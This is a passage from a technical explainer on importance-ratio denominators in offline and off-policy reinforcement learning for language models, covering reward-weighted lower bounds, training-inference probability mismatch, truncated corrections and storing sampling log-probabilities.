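Changing only the denominator raises the score from 41.7 to 47.5. The ratio π/π_old stays close to 1, so that variant is almost the same as imitation and scores similarly. In both studies, setting the teacher's probability to 1 without reshaping was slightly worse than not using the teacher at all.

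These results don't show whether a more accurate estimate of μ would help, because neither study tried one. Yan and colleagues had already fine-tuned a model on the R1 solutions as a baseline, which would have been an obvious choice for μ̂. DeepSeek has also released R1's weights, so a developer with enough hardware could compute the true probabilities. Because R1 and the model being trained use different tokens, the developer couldn't compute a ratio for each token, but could compute one for the whole solution. Other changes also affected the scores, such as removing the usual limits on updates from the model's own solutions, which added 2.3 points in LUFFY.

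### Avoiding the ratio

Mukherjee and colleagues remove the denominator without guessing its value. For any positive number u, u is at least 1 + log u. Applying this to u = π(y)/μ(y), with rewards that are never negative, gives

V ≥ Σ μ(y) r(y) log π(y) + constant.

The term with log μ does not depend on π, so it goes into the constant. Maximising the rest is supervised fine-tuning with each response weighted by its reward. Averaging over the logged data estimates this objective without μ̂. The two sides are equal when π equals μ, so any policy that raises the lower bound above its value at μ is better than μ.

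The optimum is proportional to μ(y)r(y). In the three-response example it is (0, 0.67, 0.33), with an average reward of 0.67, compared with 0.30 under μ and the 1.00 that correct weights would allow. μ still influences the result, because B remains twice as likely as C.

The zero point of the reward also matters. Adding 1 to every reward changes the optimum to (0.38, 0.46, 0.15), which earns only 0.38 on the original scale. To reduce the variance, Mukherjee and colleagues offer a version that subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation. This makes some rewards negative, so the lower bound no longer holds. The objective can then grow without limit as the probability of a bad response approaches zero, so training has to stop early. Their algorithm stops after one pass over the data.

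Models trained to ask clarifying questions reportedly earned higher rewards than models trained with supervised fine-tuning or DPO. The method was not compared with one that uses the importance ratio, so it is unknown whether leaving out the ratio works better or worse than estimating its denominator.

A constant denominator doesn't have this problem with negative rewards, because π(y) cannot fall below zero. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tests an objective of this type, in which each solution contributes +1 or −1 times the geometric mean of its token probabilities. As a wrong solution becomes less likely, its influence shrinks. On seven mathematics benchmarks with Qwen3-4B-Base, this objective scored 46.3, compared with 47.9 for DPO and 38.8 before training. With a small Llama model, accuracy eventually collapsed.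 Oh and colleagues attribute this to training suppressing steps that incorrect solutions share with correct ones, along with the errors.

Their remedy is to calculate the weight from a prediction of the future policy, proportional at each token to

π × (π/π_ref)^λ.

This raised the score on Qwen3-4B-Base from 46.3 to 51.8. If π_ref generated the solutions, the second factor is a power of the importance ratio, so the formula partly restores the missing denominator. Oh and colleagues instead credit the gain mainly to the earlier reduction of harmful updates from incorrect solutions.

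### The same weights in two programs

A developer who samples responses from an open model may still not know μ exactly. Large-scale training usually uses one program to generate text and another to compute gradients. The two programs add numbers in different orders and round them differently, so the same model weights give slightly different token probabilities. If the developer recomputes the probabilities in the training program, the result is an estimate μ̂ of the distribution that produced the text.

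*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) measures the difference between the log-probabilities that the training and inference programs compute for Qwen3-1.7B. The average gap is small, but in some batches the largest gap is close to 1, which changes that token's weight by a factor of about 2.7. In one sentence from a larger model, the two programs gave different most likely next tokens.

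To test whether such gaps matter, the same study built a generating program whose probabilities match the training program's exactly. It then trained a 30-billion-parameter model by online reinforcement learning, changing only the generating program. With the standard program, the reward on training problems fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, whereas with exact matching the reward kept rising and reached 0.753.

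The study also compared two denominators in GRPO training of the smaller model. With exact matching, the training reward stayed around 0.93. With recomputed probabilities, it fell to about 0.40, partly recovered, and later dropped almost to zero. With the probabilities recorded at generation, it fell to about 0.4 but did not collapse completely. In the recomputed run, an average measure of divergence looked normal for the first 700 steps, although the reward was already falling.

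Recording the correct denominator was not enough because the training program computed the numerator. The optimiser improved the policy as that program computed it, but the generating program ran a slightly different policy. In a separate check on the first ten steps of training, the researchers measured token probabilities again after the update and found that 17.3% had moved in the wrong direction.

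### Truncated corrections and stored probabilities

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, study the mismatch between the token probabilities computed by the training program and the generating program. They focus on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. A tiny numerical difference can change which sub-networks a token passes through. Let p be the training program's probability for a token, q the generating program's, and k = p/q the weight that corrects the mismatch. In one trained model, the average of k² was between 23 and 24, compared with 1 if the programs agreed. Using the exact k removes the bias at each token, but a few very large weights then dominate the gradient.

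Yu and colleagues therefore cap the weight at

1 + λ(1 − p).

With λ = 1, the cap is 1.9 for a token with a probability of 0.1 and 1.1 for one with a probability of 0.9. A fixed cap mostly affects uncertain tokens, because the same disagreement between the programs moves k much further from 1 when p is small. The variable cap had the highest average accuracy on all three models tested, and every positive λ tried did better than no correction. Raising small weights, which doesn't control the variance, lowered accuracy. In the zero-mismatch study, a combination of existing corrections also closely tracked the exact-match run.

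These corrections work on single tokens and don't adjust for how often each program would have produced the preceding text. An offline method that weights whole responses multiplies the ratios of all the tokens, so the same gaps can affect it more.

Developers collecting offline data should save each token's log-probability when they sample it. This value should come from the distribution used for sampling, after temperature and top-p are applied, because it can't be reconstructed from the chosen token's raw probability alone. Developers should also save the token sequence, since converting the text back into tokens can give a different sequence.

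Stored log-probabilities also need to be precise. Yu and colleagues found that for near-certain tokens, their cap was narrower than the rounding error in the stored values, about 0.005, so rounding error was triggering it. This lowered average accuracy from 34.8 to 29.0 until they set a minimum width for the cap. Over a 300-token response, random rounding errors of up to 0.005 change the weight by only about 5%, but errors that all had that size and the same sign would change it by a factor of 4.5. Storing 32-bit values avoids the problem and takes little space, about 300 megabytes for a dataset the size of UltraFeedback with 300 tokens per response.

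Companies that keep their model weights private could publish the probability of each response along with the response. That would give developers a correct denominator for a single known sampler, though a large gap between π and μ would still produce extreme weights. Offline evaluation needs no gradients, so a developer could also compute π with the program that will serve the model. The numerator would then describe the policy that users will get.
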